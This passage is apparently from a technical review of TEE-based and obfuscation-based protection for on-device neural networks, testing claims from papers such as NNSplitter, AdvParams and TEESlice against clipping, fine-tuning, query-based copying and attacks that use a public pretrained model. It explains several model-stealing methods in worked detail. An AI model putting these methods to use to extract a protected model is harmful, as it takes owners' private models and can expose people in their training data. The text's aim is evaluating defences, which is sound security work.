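The black-box baseline in *No Privacy Left Outside* was also much lower than 50%, at 19.88% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A clipped model that scored 40% there would be twice as accurate as the black-box surrogate, without any training by the thief. By that comparison, the obfuscation would have leaked a good deal, even though it would easily pass the all-or-nothing test of keeping the thief more than five points below the victim model. So I think the experiment supports a weaker version of the second premise.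 Clipping with a single limit doesn't restore the model, but it may well recover a substantial part of its accuracy.

### What the owner gains by staying within the range

If the owner had ignored the range limit and changed the weight from −0.001 to 50, a thief could sort the weights, see that one is a hundred times larger than the next, and clip at 0.5. This would remove 99% of the error without changing any normal weights. The formula would work badly here, because it would clip to 0.01 × [−0.5, 50] = [−0.005, 0.5] and set nearly all the negative weights to −0.005.

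Clipping might not repair the model. The weight is still 0.501 too high, slightly more than the 0.476 in the worked example. An error of that size would probably do little harm if the owner picked the position at random, as in *NNSplitter*'s random control, but the model could stay broken if the owner picked it carefully.

The greater problem for the owner is that the thief now knows where the altered weight is. If the thief sets it to zero instead of 0.5, the remaining error is only 0.001. Large changes therefore fail mainly because they are easy to locate, and the range limit helps mainly by making them harder to find.

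The limit also forces the thief to clip some normal weights before reaching any altered ones, though only about five per million at 0.95. If the owner chose a stricter limit and kept altered weights within half the range, the thief would have to lower *t* below 0.5 and would clip about 16,000 normal weights per million before reaching the first altered one. However, smaller changes do less damage, so the owner would probably need more of them and would have to store more positions in the TEE. Zhou, Luo and colleagues used 0.95 throughout, so we don't know how many more changes a stricter limit would require.

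### Better ways to use the sizes of the weights

A thief who clips with a single limit uses very little of the available information. The formula compares each weight with the most extreme values in the network, regardless of the weight's layer. It also moves every outlier to the edge of the interval, even if the original value was probably elsewhere.

The original values in *NNSplitter* all lay close to the constant *c*, so a thief who knows the method could replace outliers with *c* instead of clipping them. In the worked example, replacing every weight beyond 0.45 would repair the altered weight almost perfectly, but it would also overwrite about 16 normal weights per million.

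It's unclear how much erasing a few weights would harm a model. When Chen and colleagues reset out-of-range values to zero in one image classifier, it gave wrong answers on three of five inputs. But those were values passed between layers, and a network may depend on them more than on a few individual weights. Llama-7B lost almost no accuracy when Yu, Wang and colleagues removed its largest ordinary weights, so a thief could probably erase a few in at least some models without doing much harm.

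Replacement works only if the altered weights are close to the limit. If the optimiser had stopped at 0.2, about 12,000 normal weights per million would lie within 0.01 of the altered one, and no threshold could single it out. Zhou, Luo and colleagues don't report how the altered values are distributed, so we can't tell how well this attack would work.

Setting a separate limit for each layer could also make a large difference. Suppose one layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and another's from −0.1 to 0.1. As written, *NNSplitter*'s constraint uses the range of the whole network, so the owner could raise a weight in the narrower layer to 0.95. With a single limit, the thief would have to lower *t* to 0.1 to bring that weight back into its layer's normal range. If the wider layer follows a bell curve like the one above, this would clip 63% of its weights.

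The thief could instead clip the most extreme 0.01% of weights in each layer. In a narrow layer of a million weights, this would set the clipping thresholds at about ±0.081 and leave only 9% of the altered weight's error. A dozen altered weights can greatly increase this layer's maximum but barely move the thresholds, because 0.01% of the layer is 100 weights. If the layer held 100 or more altered weights, the thief would have to clip a larger share. The thief loses most of this advantage if the owner applies the range limit to each layer separately.

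Both earlier techniques are more refined in this respect than the attack on *NNSplitter*. Chen and colleagues measure separate limits for different layers, though they need the intact network to do so. Yu, Chen and colleagues compare each vector with the average in its layer, which is much less sensitive to a single extreme value than the maximum is.

A thief could also look for irregularities in the sorted weights. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) states that the sorted weights of a trained network form a smooth curve and that partial obfuscation leaves visible clusters in it, an observation it credits to *GroupCover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In the bell-curve layer, 50 altered weights at 0.475 would form a flat step where the curve normally rises steeply. The thief could then retrain only the weights on that step.

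On these grounds, Zheng and colleagues rate *NNSplitter*'s security as low, but they don't report an attack on it. When they attacked Magnitude, a scheme that replaces a model's largest weights, the thief's copy was 2.44 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 2.60 times for an unprotected model. The thief had some training data and a public pretrained model, so the result doesn't show how much the sorting contributed. The paper is also a rough draft, with an editing placeholder still next to one of its main figures.

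*GroupCover* reports that an attacker could recover about 97% of the secret model by exploiting weak randomness in existing TEE-based schemes. Zhou, Li and colleagues locate sparse changes without a size threshold by comparing several versions of the obfuscated weights with a public model. A scheme could therefore withstand every form of clipping and still reveal which weights it altered.

### Gaps in the testing

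Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested clipping and fine-tuning separately, but a thief would naturally clip first and then fine-tune. Clipping shrinks the largest errors, so training would start from a partly working model instead of one that performs at chance. Training might then need less data, though the damage clipping does to normal weights could offset some of the gain. The thief might also be able to clip more gently, choosing the *t* that gives the best starting point for training rather than the best accuracy immediately after clipping.

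Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using averages recorded during training. Clipping changes those outputs, so the recorded averages no longer fit. After adding their clipping layers, Yu, Chen and colleagues ran the training data through the network again to update the averages. A thief could do the same with a modest number of unlabelled images, which would take less work than fine-tuning. Zhou, Luo and colleagues don't mention this step, so their curve may understate what clipping can achieve.

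No later paper appears to have repeated the clipping test on *NNSplitter* or a similar scheme. Zheng and colleagues tested fine-tuning, query-based copying, comparison with public weights and statistical searches for decoys, but not clipping. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (2025), a follow-up to the patch defence, also deals with feature norms rather than weights. The evidence on clipping as an attack on obfuscated weights therefore comes from one experiment on small image classifiers, run by the scheme's designers. Their code is public, so other researchers could test separate limits for each layer, or replacement with *c*, without rebuilding the scheme.

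## Fine-tuning as a way to restore accuracy

In the published tests on sparse obfuscation, fine-tuning on 1,000 to 5,000 labelled images returned disabled image classifiers to between about half and two-thirds of their original accuracy. *NNSplitter* and *AdvParams* both count this as resistance because the model stays well below its original accuracy. But neither paper reports the accuracy a thief could have reached with the same images and no stolen weights, so the third premise, that fine-tuning on limited data cannot restore the model, remains largely untested.

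### How training repairs damage it cannot locate

Fine-tuning works like ordinary training, except that it starts from the stolen weights. The thief runs labelled examples through the model, calculates the loss L and moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new *w* = *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The thief doesn't need to know which weights the owner altered. *AdvParams* uses the same gradient in the opposite direction to reduce the model's accuracy.

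In the earlier example of a small layer with input (2, 1), the first output should be 1. The weights for that output were 0.5 and 0, but the owner raised the first to 4, so the output is now 8. Suppose the thief knows that the right output is 1 and uses half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for each weight is the error, 7, times that weight's input, or 14 and 7. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the weights to 2.6 and −0.7 and the output to 4.5. Each further step halves the remaining error, and the weights converge to 1.2 and −1.4.

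The output is now correct, although the altered weight is still 0.7 too high and a weight that was correct has moved by 1.4 to offset it. This repair works only for inputs like the one in the training data. For the input (1, 2), the original layer gives 0.5 and the repaired one gives −1.6. If the thief trains on both inputs, only the original pair of weights fits.

A real network has far more weights than the thief has examples, so many different settings fit the thief's data, and gradient descent usually finds one fairly close to where it started. Staying close should help against sparse obfuscation, because the file still contains nearly all of the owner's trained weights. In *NNSplitter*'s VGG-11 for CIFAR-10, only 876 of 28 million weights differ from the original. The thief needs to stop a few wrong signals from overwhelming the rest, which ought to take less data than training from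 scratch.

### What the thief can adjust

More data rules out repairs that work only on the training examples. A class label carries less information than the exact output in the example above, because a label such as "cat" indicates only which score should be highest. A thief who has only labels therefore needs more examples than the arithmetic gives.

The learning rate and the number of steps have to suit each other. In the small layer, a rate of 0.01 needs about 50 steps to reduce the error from 7 to 0.5, while a rate of 0.5 overshoots and increases the error by half at every step. In a large network, a high rate can also overwrite intact weights, and a low one may leave the model close to its damaged state, so a competent thief will try several rates. *Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues) describes a scheme that hides a model among decoy layers. It reports that the scheme resisted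 attacks at various learning rates with 10% of the training data, while two earlier schemes failed.

The thief also chooses which layers to train. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) describes the two usual options for image networks, which are to freeze the convolutional layers and train a new final layer, or to train some or all of the convolutional layers too. A final layer has relatively few weights and needs few examples, but training it alone leaves any damage in the earlier layers. Training every layer can offset damage anywhere in the network, but with a greater risk of overfitting a small sample.

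### *NNSplitter*'s results

Zhou, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned obfuscated VGG-11 models for three datasets on random samples of 1% to 10% of the training data, with five trials at each size. Accuracy generally rose with sample size, but it fluctuated. They attribute the fluctuations to some images being more useful than others.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on 10% of the data (5,000 images) raised the obfuscated model's accuracy from 10.78% to 48.75%, compared with 92.39% for the original model. This recovered 47% of the lost accuracy, so the obfuscation survived the attack in the sense that the fine-tuned model was still much less accurate than the original. It is unclear how much effort went into the attack, because the description omits the learning rate, number of steps and choice of layers.

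For comparison, they disabled the same network by changing its normalisation layers. After rescaling a layer's outputs, these layers multiply each channel by a learned scale and add a learned offset. Setting every scale to 1 and every offset to 0 changed 5,504 numbers and reduced accuracy to 13.77%. Fine-tuning on 10% of the data then restored it to 59.15%, 10.4 percentage points higher than for *NNSplitter*.

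The comparison supports their view that altered convolutional weights are harder to reconstruct than normalisation parameters. The true difference may be larger, because a thief would immediately notice scales of exactly 1 and offsets of exactly 0, the usual values in an untrained network. The thief could then freeze the intact weights and train only those 5,504 numbers, which should need less data than training all 28 million.

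### Why damage to one layer is easy to repair

Zhou, Luo and colleagues also tested changing only the first or only the last layer of VGG-11, keeping the number of model secrets fixed, and then fine-tuned on 10% of the data. Changing only the last layer lowered accuracy by less than two points, and fine-tuning recovered most of that loss. Changing only the first layer disabled the model as thoroughly as *NNSplitter* does, but fine-tuning undid the protection.

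The network's structure probably explains this. If only the last layer is damaged, the earlier layers still turn each image into useful features, and the thief has to refit only the step that converts features into class scores. If only the first layer is damaged, the later layers still respond correctly to correct input, so the gradient passing back through them is a reliable guide to how the first layer should change. The first layer is also small, with just 1,728 weights in a standard VGG-11 for colour images.

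When the damage is spread across layers, each layer receives distorted input from earlier layers and a gradient that has passed through damaged later layers. A change that lowers the loss may compensate for another layer's error and become harmful once that layer improves. The single-layer tests are the best evidence that *NNSplitter* makes fine-tuning harder by spreading its changes across layers.

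The protected layer's position has a different effect when the owner trains the whole network with a secret key. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (2021), the key determines how the network rearranges a chosen layer's output during training. After 30 epochs (passes through the attacker's data) of fine-tuning without the key, models that used the key at the third or fourth layer worked as well as they did with the correct key. The model that used it at the initial convolution was the most resistant, because all the later layers had been trained on rearranged input and the attacker had to retrain most of the network. In *NNSplitter*'s first-layer test, by contrast, the later layers had been trained on normal input and needed no change.

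### *AdvParams*' three attacks

Xue and colleagues tested fine-tuning, pruning and the adaptive attack described earlier, which reruns the encryption procedure. The table gives accuracy after each attack. For pruning, it shows the best result among nine rates from 10% to 90%.

| Attack | Attacker's data | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10.36% | 10.86% | 6.94% |
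| Fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 10% of test set | 11.06% | 30.69% | 33.52% |
| Fine-tuning, 50 epochs | 10% of test set | 32.71% | 39.12% | 50.92% |
| Fine-tuning, 100 epochs | 10% of test set | 51.14% | 43.80% | 61.66% |
| Pruning | None | 17.65% | 15.51% | 8.21% |
| Adaptive attack | Not stated | 56.28% | 62.03% | 63.92% |
| Original model | – | 91.01% | 92.02% | 94.85% |

Xue and colleagues used 10% of the test set for fine-tuning and measured accuracy on the remaining 90%. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave the attacker 1,000 images, about 2% of the size of the training set. The attack on *NNSplitter* reached 48.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images, so *NNSplitter* may resist fine-tuning better than Xue and colleagues' method, though the two were tested on different networks.

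Accuracy was still rising when the experiment stopped. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose 4.5 points between epochs 80 and 90 and 7.1 points in the last ten epochs. The compute required would not have forced an attacker to stop there, since 100 epochs on 1,000 images is 100,000 image presentations, while the original CIFAR-10 model needed 10 million (200 epochs on 50,000 images). The final row of fine-tuning results is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy this attacker could achieve.

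These results also cast doubt on shorter tests. In *EdgePro*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) lock a model by training it to work only when certain units have secret values. They fine-tuned the locked model on 10% of the test data, for 10 epochs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 20 epochs on two harder datasets. They found it more robust than three competing schemes, and they attribute this to fine-tuning changing the weights only slightly when training effort is limited. But a thief can train for longer. If Xue and colleagues had stopped after 10 epochs, their Fashion-MNIST model would have appeared almost perfectly protected, at 11.06% accuracy.

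Fine-tuning also recovered less accuracy in models where the owner had altered weights in more layers. It recovered 62% of the lost accuracy in the traffic-sign model (4 altered layers), 51% in the clothing model (6) and 41% in the CIFAR-10 model (14). This order fits *NNSplitter*'s finding about spreading damage, but the three models also differ in architecture, dataset and training, so the comparison is only weak evidence that spreading the changes limits recovery.

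The pruning test provides little evidence about the third premise because Xue and colleagues measured accuracy after pruning without retraining the model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues point out that heavy pruning itself lowers accuracy and can give a false impression of protection, so in their test they fine-tuned the model after pruning it.

The adaptive attack reached higher accuracy than 100 epochs of fine-tuning on all three datasets, by 18 points on CIFAR-10, although it involves no training. It makes large corrections to a few weights that are likely to have been encrypted, whereas gradient descent makes small corrections to all the weights. The attacker needs some labelled images to calculate the gradients. The owner used 300 for the encryption, but Xue and colleagues don't say how many the attacker had. An attacker could follow the adaptive attack with fine-tuning, starting from 62%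 accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 11%, but they tested the two only separately. They write in their introduction that accuracy was still as low as 17.64% after the three attacks, but this is true only of pruning.

### Four starting points

To interpret an accuracy such as 48.75%, we need to compare training runs that use the same data and the same settings but different initial weights:

- **The obfuscated weights** show what the thief gets by repairing the stolen file.
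- **Random weights** show how much the labelled data can teach a new network without any help.
- **A public pretrained model** shows what the thief can get from freely available weights. This is the black-box baseline.
- **The unprotected victim** shows the most the thief could hope for. The owner should fine-tune this one as well, because training on a small sample can itself lower a good model's accuracy.

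A thief will use whichever of the first three works best. Suppose that training from random weights on the same 5,000 images gave 30% accuracy. Starting from *NNSplitter*'s obfuscated weights would then have gained the thief almost 19 points, which is a substantial leak. If training from random weights gave 70% instead, the obfuscated weights would be a worse starting point than random ones, as the owner intends, but the thief could discard them and have a model with 70% accuracy. The reported 48.75% is compatible with both cases, and in the second it understates what the thief can do.

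The next table shows which of these results the papers report. The *NNSplitter* and *AdvParams* figures are for CIFAR-10. Zhou, Li and colleagues applied an *NNSplitter*-type sparse mask to language and image models, and their figures are averages over ten tests.

| Starting weights | *NNSplitter* (5,000 images) | *AdvParams* (1,000 images) | Zhou, Li and colleagues (1% of task data) |
|---|---|---|---|
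| Obfuscated | 48.75% | 43.80% | 39.61% |
| Random | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Public pretrained | Not reported | Not reported | 62.51% |
| Unprotected victim | 92.39%, not fine-tuned | 92.02%, not fine-tuned | 91.11%, fine-tuned |

Zhou, Li and colleagues conclude that obfuscated weights are a destructive starting point for fine-tuning, worse than the public model. That would help protect the owner's model, at least against plain fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether their numbers support the conclusion. In the text, they treat 39.61% as the accuracy after training from the obfuscated weights, but in the results caption they describe it as the accuracy of the exposed model. Guessing would score about 40% on this mix of tasks, so either the training made no progress or the figure is for a model that had not been fine-tuned.

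Tampered weights could even be a worse starting point for training than random ones. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) describes attacks that alter a network's initial weights before training while preserving their overall statistics. Those attacks are designed to work whichever training method follows. *NNSplitter* instead changes a few hundred weights to maximise the immediate loss, and its objective does not penalise a model that is easy to retrain.

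Locked weights can also be easy to repair. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) describes a scheme that injects a secret signal into the network's internal values and, in its most effective version, trains the network to choose an extra "reject" class when the signal is wrong. After testing several attacks, including fine-tuning, Yan concludes that the scheme does not withstand an attacker who has the leaked weights and a small amount of labelled data.

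Chakraborty and colleagues describe the sign-flipping scheme HPNN as robust to fine-tuning. Yet *Deep-Lock* (2020), a competing scheme, cites HPNN's own results as showing that an attacker with 10% of the training data can reach 78.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST. So 5,000 CIFAR-10 images are enough to train some network, from some starting point, to far above 48.75%. It is unclear from this result whether the locked weights helped or the images alone were sufficient, but it does make the second of the two cases described earlier plausible for *NNSplitter*.

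The evidence therefore supports only a narrow form of the third premise. The designers' fine-tuning on up to 5,000 images did not restore the original accuracy under either sparse scheme. For both schemes, it is unknown whether the obfuscated weights gave the thief any advantage over random initialisation. Testing this requires only a randomly initialised copy of the same network, fine-tuned on the same few thousand images.

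### Whether the thief's data is really limited

Zhou, Luo and colleagues assume that the thief has limited data, because a thief with plenty would not need to steal a model. This reasoning holds if the thief must pay people to label images. But a thief who owns the device can use its working copy of the victim model to label any image for free.

Such a thief needs only unlabelled images of roughly the right kind. Someone who controls the operating system can feed the app stored images instead of the camera's output. If the phone classifies ten images a second, it labels 5,000 in just over eight minutes and 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, in under an hour and a half. A model with 92% accuracy will get some labels wrong, but a thief who wants to imitate the model can tolerate its mistakes. An online service can limit queries or charge for them, but developers have less control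 over an app that works offline, and a strict limit might also block legitimate uses such as classifying live video.

Later threat models allow such queries but cap them. Zhou, Li and colleagues, like *No Privacy Left Outside*, limit the attacker's data to less than about 1% of the original training set. Bai and colleagues allow up to 10% of the original training data and a limited number of queries. These caps make schemes comparable, but they don't reflect any limit in the phone itself. A determined thief could easily exceed them for everyday photographs. For medical scans or factory sensor output, suitable inputs may be hard to find even without labels, so a cap of a few hundred examples may be realistic.

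Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested *EdgePro* against two query-based copying attacks. Copies made by querying the locked model scored below 10% on handwritten digits, because its answers were useless. But locking more units gave no effective protection when the attacker could query an authorised model. To bring a copy's accuracy down to 11.85% in that case, the researchers had to add noise to the model's outputs, a separate defence.

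Hiding the weights can't prevent a thief from training a copy on labels obtained by querying the model. More queries also raise the black-box baseline, which is the accuracy a thief can reach without the weights, so success with 50,000 labels would not by itself show that the obfuscation had failed. The obfuscation should be judged by how many queries the exposed weights save. If a thief needs 5,000 labels to train a good model from the obfuscated file but 50,000 from random weights, the file has leaked a great deal.

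Starting weights affect query-based theft in general. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) compared attackers who began with public pretrained weights to attackers who began with random ones. The copies that began with random weights were much worse, even when the attacker used the victim model's architecture and queried the victim with its own training data. Attackers without pretrained weights needed many more queries to obtain a comparable model.

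## When the attacker also has the public pretrained model

Developers often make a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which an attacker can download and use to estimate hidden or damaged weights. Zhang and colleagues attacked five published systems that keep part of a model in a TEE, using the public model and a small number of queries. In most of their tests, the stolen copy came close to the private model's accuracy. So for fine-tuned models, the fourth premise, that the attacker has no other useful information, is usually false.

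### Using the public ancestor

The thief first has to work out which public model the owner started from. The exposed part of the file shows the number and shape of the layers, which rules out most candidates. The thief can then compare the remaining candidates' weights with the exposed ones. The weights of the owner's starting model should be much closer than those of any unrelated model.

ShadowNet, one of the five systems, shuffles the filters in each layer and adds random masks to them. Zhang and colleagues removed the masks, then matched each filter to the nearest one in the same layer of the public model. This put more than 95% of the filters back in their correct positions.

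Next, the attacker replaces the hidden weights with their values from the public model. Suppose four weights in the public model are 0.50, −0.20, 0.10 and 0.80, and fine-tuning changed them to 0.52, −0.19, 0.07 and 0.81. If the owner hides the last one in the TEE, the attacker copies the other three from the device and uses 0.80 for the fourth. The error is 0.01, and a little further training may remove it.

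The same comparison works against sparse obfuscation. If the owner leaves all four weights in the file but raises the third to 0.75, it differs from its public value by 0.65, while the others differ by at most 0.02. The thief can replace it with the public value, 0.10, which is only 0.03 from the private value. Keeping altered weights inside the normal range, as *NNSplitter* does, gives no protection here, because the thief compares each weight with its public value instead of with the rest of the layer. Zhou, Li and colleagues' attack on sparse changes uses this kind of comparison.

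This attack requires the exact pretrained model that the owner fine-tuned. If two networks are trained separately from random weights, their individual weights won't match this way, even if the networks share an architecture and a task. An owner who trained from scratch and never released an earlier version is therefore much safer from this attack.

### The attack on five ways of splitting a model

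Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 papers on dividing a model between a TEE and a GPU, ten of which fitted their threat model. They sorted these ten into five groups by what the TEE holds, then built and attacked one system from each group. Most of the systems hide some weights and leave the rest readable, but SOTER and ShadowNet also disguise the weights they expose.

The attack has three stages:

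1. **Build a starting model.** The thief takes a public model with the victim's architecture and overwrites its weights with the private ones that the system exposes. If the system disguises them, the thief first undoes the disguise.
2. **Query and train.** The thief runs inputs through the protected model, records its answers and trains the starting model on them. The budget was less than 1% of the size of the training set, and the thief saw only the chosen label, not the model's confidence. The researchers checked 24 popular Android apps, and all of them returned only labels.
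3. **Look for training data.** The thief uses the finished copy to guess whether a given example was in the owner's private training set. This is a membership inference attack, and it threatens the people in the data more than the owner's investment.

The table gives the copy's accuracy for ResNet-18 on two tasks. The last column is the copy's accuracy divided by the black-box baseline, averaged over three networks and four datasets.

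| What the TEE holds | System | CIFAR-10 | UTKFace | Average multiple of black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box baseline) | – | 95.91% | 90.78% | 4.28 |
| The last layer | DarkneTZ | 87.55% | 85.65% | 3.92 |
| The first four layers | Serdab | 93.94% | 84.65% | 4.03 |
| The largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 89.92% | 64.99% | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of layers | SOTER | 92.61% | 76.43% | 3.76 |
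| The non-linear steps, with other layers disguised | ShadowNet | 91.58% | 89.42% | 4.28 |
| Everything (black-box baseline) | – | 19.88% | 45.41% | 1.00 |

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues report that the copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 4.24 times with no protection. That range excludes Serdab and ShadowNet, which protected the model less well. The paper prints an average of 4.28 times for ShadowNet, but the individual accuracies average about 3.98 times, so either some of them or the printed average must be wrong. The conclusion is the same either way. On CIFAR-10, the five copies of ResNet-18 closed 89% to 97% of the gap between the black-box and white-box baselines.

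The multiples probably overstate the leak, because the black-box attack was weak. In a separate test on a language model, the attack's copy scored 50.92% on a task with two possible answers, so it had learned essentially nothing from the queries. Zhou, Li and colleagues trained from a public model with a similar amount of data and did much better than guessing. A stronger black-box attack would reduce the multiples, but copies of partly hidden models would still have reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

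The ranking was similar for membership inference. The black-box attacker did no better than chance. Across the five systems, the attack's average accuracy ranged from 1.16 times the black-box attacker's (against SOTER) to 1.39 times (against ShadowNet). With no protection, it was also 1.39 times.

DarkneTZ and Magnitude had reported good protection against attackers who did not start from a public model, so their results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues'. DarkneTZ hides only the layer that turns features into class scores, which an attacker can retrain with few examples. Serdab hides the earliest layers, which in image networks mostly detect edges and textures. These features are useful for almost any picture, so the same layers from the public model are likely to be a good substitute.

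### Why no split was safe

An owner could respond by moving more of the model into the TEE. Zhang and colleagues tested this by increasing the protected share until the attacker's copy was only about as accurate as the black-box one. On average, the TEE then had to do 82% of the model's computation in the system that hides the last layers first, and 91% to 95% in the other three adjustable systems. ShadowNet has no such setting. The researchers estimate that a TEE computes about 30 times more slowly than a GPU. At 82%, the model would therefore take about 25 times as long as on the GPU alone, which is little better than the 30 times for running all of it in the TEE.

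Results also vary widely around the averages. With AlexNet, hiding the last layers worked at 39% of the computation on two datasets but required 100% on the other two. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to five networks and found the same variation. With ResNet-34, Magnitude's standard setting held the copy to 14.31% on CIFAR-10 and 45.87% on UTKFace, both close to the black-box baseline. On CIFAR-100, with the same network and setting, the copy reached 74.68%, compared with 17.22% for the baseline.

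An owner can't predict the safe share from the architecture or from results on another dataset. The owner has to find it by running the attack at many settings for each new model, and a better attack could later make the chosen setting unsafe.

Li and colleagues grouped *NNSplitter* with Magnitude and wrote that the weights it exposes still reveal a great deal. They did not attack it, because its obfuscation takes a lot of training to produce. The grouping is questionable. Magnitude hides a model's largest weights, while *NNSplitter* changes weights close to the median, so results for one are weak evidence about the other. But *NNSplitter* leaves more than 99.9% of the private weights readable, which is the weakness the attack exploits.

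### TEESlice

Zhang and colleagues attribute all five failures to the owners training the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide. Training had adjusted every weight, so each carried some private information that no later division of the model could isolate.

TEESlice, an alternative defense, divides the model before training. The owner uses a public model as a fixed backbone and adds small private layers, called slices, that connect nearby backbone layers. The owner trains only the slices on the private data. The device then runs the backbone's matrix multiplications on the GPU and everything private in the TEE, so an attacker who copies the GPU's weights gets only the public model's weights.

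The slices have to be small, and the owner gets them there by pruning:

1. Attach many slices, each 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds. Multiply each slice's output by a trainable number α, which sets how much influence the slice has.
2. Train the slices and the values of α together, with a penalty for complexity, and remove the slices with the smallest α.
3. Check the accuracy. If it is above 99% of the victim's, remove a few more slices. If not, leave them in place.
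4. Train again and repeat from step 3 for a fixed number of rounds. Keep the last model that passed the check.

Data still has to pass between the TEE and the GPU, and a thief who could read enough of it could work out the slices. The TEE therefore adds a random number, called a one-time pad, to every value it sends, so the GPU never receives the original value. Suppose the value is 5, the backbone weight is 3 and the pad is 90, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. The TEE sends 95. The GPU multiplies it by 3 to get 285 and returns the remainder, 83. The TEE has already computed the pad's contribution, 3 × 90 = 270, which has a remainder of 68. It subtracts 68 from 83 to get 15, which is 3 × 5.

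Attackers' copies of TEESlice models were on average 1.23 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, and membership inference did no better than guessing. Individual results can be further from the baseline. On CIFAR-10, the copy of a VGG-16 model scored 30.87%, compared with 14.62% for the baseline. Some of this gap is probably noise, because two attacks on ResNet-18 that apparently began from the same public network scored 25.63% and 17.33%. Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker up to 30,000 queries on CIFAR-100 and found no statistically significant difference from the black-box attack. The design is a better reason for confidence, because the exposed weights were never trained on private data.

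**Accuracy.** The average loss was 0.34% of the original accuracy, excluding AlexNet, which improved because its backbone was a better network. Some losses were larger, such as ResNet-18's drop from 79.94% to 76.79% on CIFAR-100, which exceeds the 1% the pruning rule is supposed to allow.

The TEE did 4.95% of the computation on average. On a desktop computer, a protected ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 classified about 64 images a second, compared with 8 when the whole model ran in the TEE and 289 on an unprotected GPU. A faster GPU would hardly help, because the GPU's computation took less than 3% of the time, while moving data back and forth took 36%.

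These speeds don't include the work of preparing the pads. Calculating what a pad contributes to a layer's output requires running it through that layer, which takes as much computation as processing a real input. The TEE can do this in advance while the device is idle, or the owner's servers can do it and send the results. Responding to reviewers who worried about heavy long-term use, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a device request a new batch when fewer than 5% of its pads remain. An app that has to work offline for long periods might run out of pads.

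Reusing pads can destroy the protection. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, studied systems that store a small set of pads and mix them in new proportions for each input. Each mixture looks random but is a combination of the same few pads, so an attacker who records enough of them can separate the pads from the data with ordinary algebra. In about six minutes, Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight language model protected by another scheme, without needing a public pretrained model. TEESlice as published uses each pad once, so the attack does not apply to it, but it would apply to a version that reused pads.

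Memory may be a problem on phones. TEESlice needed between 32 and 64 MB of secure memory, which suited the desktop's Intel TEE. According to *AttestLLM* (2025), Arm TrustZone typically offers 10 to 32 MB, and only one of the 20 combinations of network and dataset would have fitted in that.

TEESlice also can't protect a finished model without retraining, and it needs a good public backbone for the task. It doesn't help an owner whose advantage is the backbone itself.

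### Private adapters in larger models

Large language models suit this approach because many developers already train them in a similar way. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the public weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters, which can serve as the slices. Li and colleagues tried this on vision transformers, image models built like language models. The adapters left after pruning needed about 0.09% of the computation. The researchers measured accuracy and computation but did not try to steal these models. They did attack a protected version of BART, a language model, and the copies averaged 55.49% on three tasks, compared with 56.05% for the black-box baseline and 81.46% with no protection.

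One-time pads don't work well with attention, the step in which a transformer compares parts of its input with one another. An ordinary layer multiplies the input by fixed weights, so the TEE can work out the pad's effect beforehand. Attention multiplies two values that both depend on the input. If these are *q* and *k*, with pads *r* and *s*, the GPU computes

(*q* + *r*)(*k* + *s*) = *qk* + *qs* + *rk* + *rs*

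The TEE needs *qk*. It can compute *rs* in advance, but it has to compute *qs* and *rk* for each new input, and each takes as much work as computing *qk* directly. Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention steps with a simpler version that multiplies only by fixed weights. Because that version is less accurate, training determines which steps can be replaced without losing too much accuracy.

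Putting every adapter in the TEE also requires sending data in and out of it at every layer. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this traffic by protecting only the adapters that would help a thief most. It adds random noise to adapters during training, uses reinforcement learning to rank the adapters by their effect on model stealing, and leaves the low-ranked ones on the GPU. It also shrinks the protected adapters. Stolen copies reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the TEE held everything. Responses were two to three times faster than with earlier methods, and the TEE needed a quarter of the memory.

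AegisGuard gains speed by putting some privately trained weights back where an attacker can read them, so its security again depends on a measurement of which weights matter. Its ranking is more careful than choosing "the last layer" or "the largest 1%", but Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the measurement for every new model.

In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) keep much more inside the TEE, including the adapters and most of the attention calculations. Their four-layer version of LLaMA-2 produced 8.4 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 1.8 when run entirely in the TEE and 17.4 on an unprotected GPU. They tested it only against someone trying to steal the model by sending queries, so their tests provide little evidence of what the exposed parts reveal.

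### Protecting the whole model

If the TEE holds all the weights, the public pretrained model helps the attacker no more than it would help any black-box attacker. The usual objection is that running the whole model inside the TEE is too slow. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports that a fully shielded language model takes 112 times as long to respond as an unprotected one, compared with 1.49 times for an obfuscation scheme. But most of the shielded model's delay comes from running without an accelerator.

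TZ-LLM (Wang and colleagues) runs a whole language model inside TrustZone and gives the TEE access to the phone's neural processor. The processor's driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and any error in it could open the TEE to attack. TZ-LLM therefore leaves scheduling and power management in the ordinary operating system and uses a driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts protected jobs. This also avoids restarting the full driver, which takes 32 milliseconds, each time the processor switches between the ordinary operating system and the TEE.

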